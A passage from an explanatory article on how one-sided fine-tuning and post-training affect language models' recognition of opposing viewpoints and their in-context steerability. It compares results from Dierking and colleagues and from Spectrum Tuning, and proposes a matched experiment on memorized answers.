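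The models had trained only on multiple-choice questions, so free-form steerability might have lasted longer because the format was new. The preference did carry over to free-form answers, which moved from a neutral 4.00 to 6.09 on the trained side when no instruction was given. In the RLHF runs, free-form steerability also fell with longer training, to between 4.30 and 5.50, but a weaker penalty didn't lower it further. It ended at 4.31 with β = 0.1 and at 5.38 with the weaker penalty of β = 0.001.

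### Training on recognition alone

If losing recognition caused the loss of steerability, restoring recognition should restore steerability. To test this, Dierking and colleagues further trained the final SFT versions of Llama-3.1 on recognition questions only, with both viewpoints equally represented.

| Llama-3.1 | Default on the trained side | Recognition | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 76% | 88% |
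| After one-sided SFT | 100% | 11% | 0.9% |
| After recognition training | 90% | 94% | 95% |

(The first row is 50% by design, because half the runs train towards each side.) Both abilities passed 90% after a few updates, and the models ended up easier to steer than at the start. Free-form steerability, averaged over instructions to take either side, rose to 6.63, also above the original 6.28. In ten of the 12 runs, the default remained on the trained side for at least 92% of questions. The main exception was a model trained to prefer immediate benefits and tradition over future rewards, for which that share dropped to 35%.

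Such a quick recovery suggests that one-sided training had mostly hidden the models' knowledge of the other viewpoint, but it doesn't show that the models had lacked recognition. The recognition and steering prompts are similarly worded, as the researchers acknowledge, and the right option in both depends on the stated principle. Recognition training may have taught the models to use the principle again, which would help with both tasks. One could distinguish these explanations by training models to match viewpoints to paragraphs of prose, without A or B options, and checking whether multiple-choice steerability returned.

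Either way, a developer may be able to restore steerability without giving up the default. The paper also proposes controlling the default itself by adding a penalty when the mix of viewpoints in a model's answers departs from a chosen target. In two small trials, the penalty brought the mix closer to the target while the model learned another preference. It is not yet known whether the penalty preserves steerability.

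### Base and tuned versions of released models

Dierking and colleagues trained on 230 questions that all have the same slant, and they say their experiment isn't meant to describe released models, whose training combines many aims. The best evidence on released models comes from *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the term "in-context steerability" and compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B.

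Their typical prompt describes a task, lists some of one person's answers to a survey, and has the model predict that person's next answer. None of their prompts tell the model to take a side. To do well, the model has to set aside the most common answer when the examples point to a different one. The tuned models were significantly less accurate than their base versions in 35 of 76 comparisons and significantly more accurate in only 7. On ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, with demonstrations in the same format, they did better in 8 of 24 comparisons and worse in 2, so tuning hadn't made them worse at using examples in general. The researchers also tried three prompt formats on each tuned model and used the best.

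The drops in accuracy were often small. Gemma's accuracy in predicting individuals' answers to the World Values Survey fell from 42.1% to 40.4%, Qwen's from 41.1% to 40.6% and Llama's from 41.6% to 39.4%. The average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer, changed far more. For Gemma it rose from 1.50 to 4.10, which means the typical probability of the actual answer fell from 22% to under 2%.

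Sorensen and colleagues count both results as lost steerability, but the second is partly overconfidence. A tuned model could learn as much from the examples as its base version and still score badly because it puts nearly all its probability on one guess. In that case the low score would reflect mode collapse, not a loss of steerability. Accuracy is the safer measure, but the scores are averages over prompts with different numbers of examples. A model that starts with a poor guess and then learns well from the examples could have the same average as one that starts well and learns little. Plotting accuracy against the number of examples would distinguish the two.

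Explicit instructions give nearly the opposite result. On the instruction-following test IFEval, the tuned Llama scored 79% and its base version 30%. Ordinary post-training therefore seems to make models better at following explicit instructions and somewhat worse at inferring an unusual pattern from examples. The one-sided training in the cultural-value experiment damaged instruction-following, which ordinary post-training usually improves, so *Spectrum Tuning* doesn't confirm that released models lose steerability in the same way.

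Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning creates strong preferences that are hard to override with demonstrations, or that it relies too much on tasks with a single right answer. They didn't compare training stages, so we can't tell from their data whether SFT or preference optimization is the cause. They did find a remedy similar to recognition training. Fine-tuning the already tuned models on a wide range of tasks like these reduced their loss on multiple-choice questions from 2.62 to 1.08, compared with 1.19 for the base models. The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, and much larger ones might behave differently.

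### The missing test on memorized answers

After one-sided SFT, Llama-3.1 followed instructions for both sides on 0.9% of the cultural-value questions. In Lou and colleagues' Memo Trap test, which uses famous phrases, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the requested ending alone about 30% of the time, on phrases it otherwise always completed in the usual way. The gap might suggest that post-training habits are much harder to override than memorized text, but the two figures come from different tests.

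The comparison isn't fair, because two responses that a model "always" gives can differ greatly in how strongly it favors them. Suppose a model gives a famous ending 99% of the time and a trained viewpoint 99.9999% of the time, and an instruction lowers the log-odds of each by 8. The famous ending drops to about 3%, while the viewpoint stays above 99%. Without the instruction, both would have looked like 100% in a few dozen samples. This matters in practice, since DPO models with nearly the same default differed greatly in steerability depending on β.

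No published experiment has strengthened a memorized response in the same controlled way and then tested instructions against it. Work on memorized facts comes closest, but comparisons such as those by Fouilhé and colleagues vary the amount of post-training along with everything else. Dierking and colleagues cite one study that tracked models during instruction tuning and found that they relied on the prompt over memory more at first and then less. It changed the instruction training, not the strength of the memorized fact.

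*Memory Dial* (2026) describes how to train families of models that differ only in one setting, which controls how strongly they memorize. A matched experiment could use two copies of one base model and some invented sayings with no natural ending. One copy would learn the endings by next-token prediction on ordinary documents, and the other by SFT or DPO on chat requests. Training would stop when both copies gave the endings the same log-odds over a chosen alternative. Both would then need the same brief instruction training on unrelated tasks, so that the first copy could respond to requests. Afterward, the log-odds would need to be checked again to confirm that they still matched.

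If the same instruction overrode the ending equally well in both copies, the strength of the response would matter more than the stage of training that produced it. If the instruction worked much less well in one copy, how that copy learned the ending would matter too. The result would apply most directly to text learned late in pretraining, because a saying added to a finished base model hasn't been through the trillions of tokens of further training that usually follow a memorized proverb. The experiment would also need several runs of each kind. Dierking and colleagues trained only one model per configuration, which is enough to detect a fall from 88% to 0.9% but might not reveal a modest difference between two sources.
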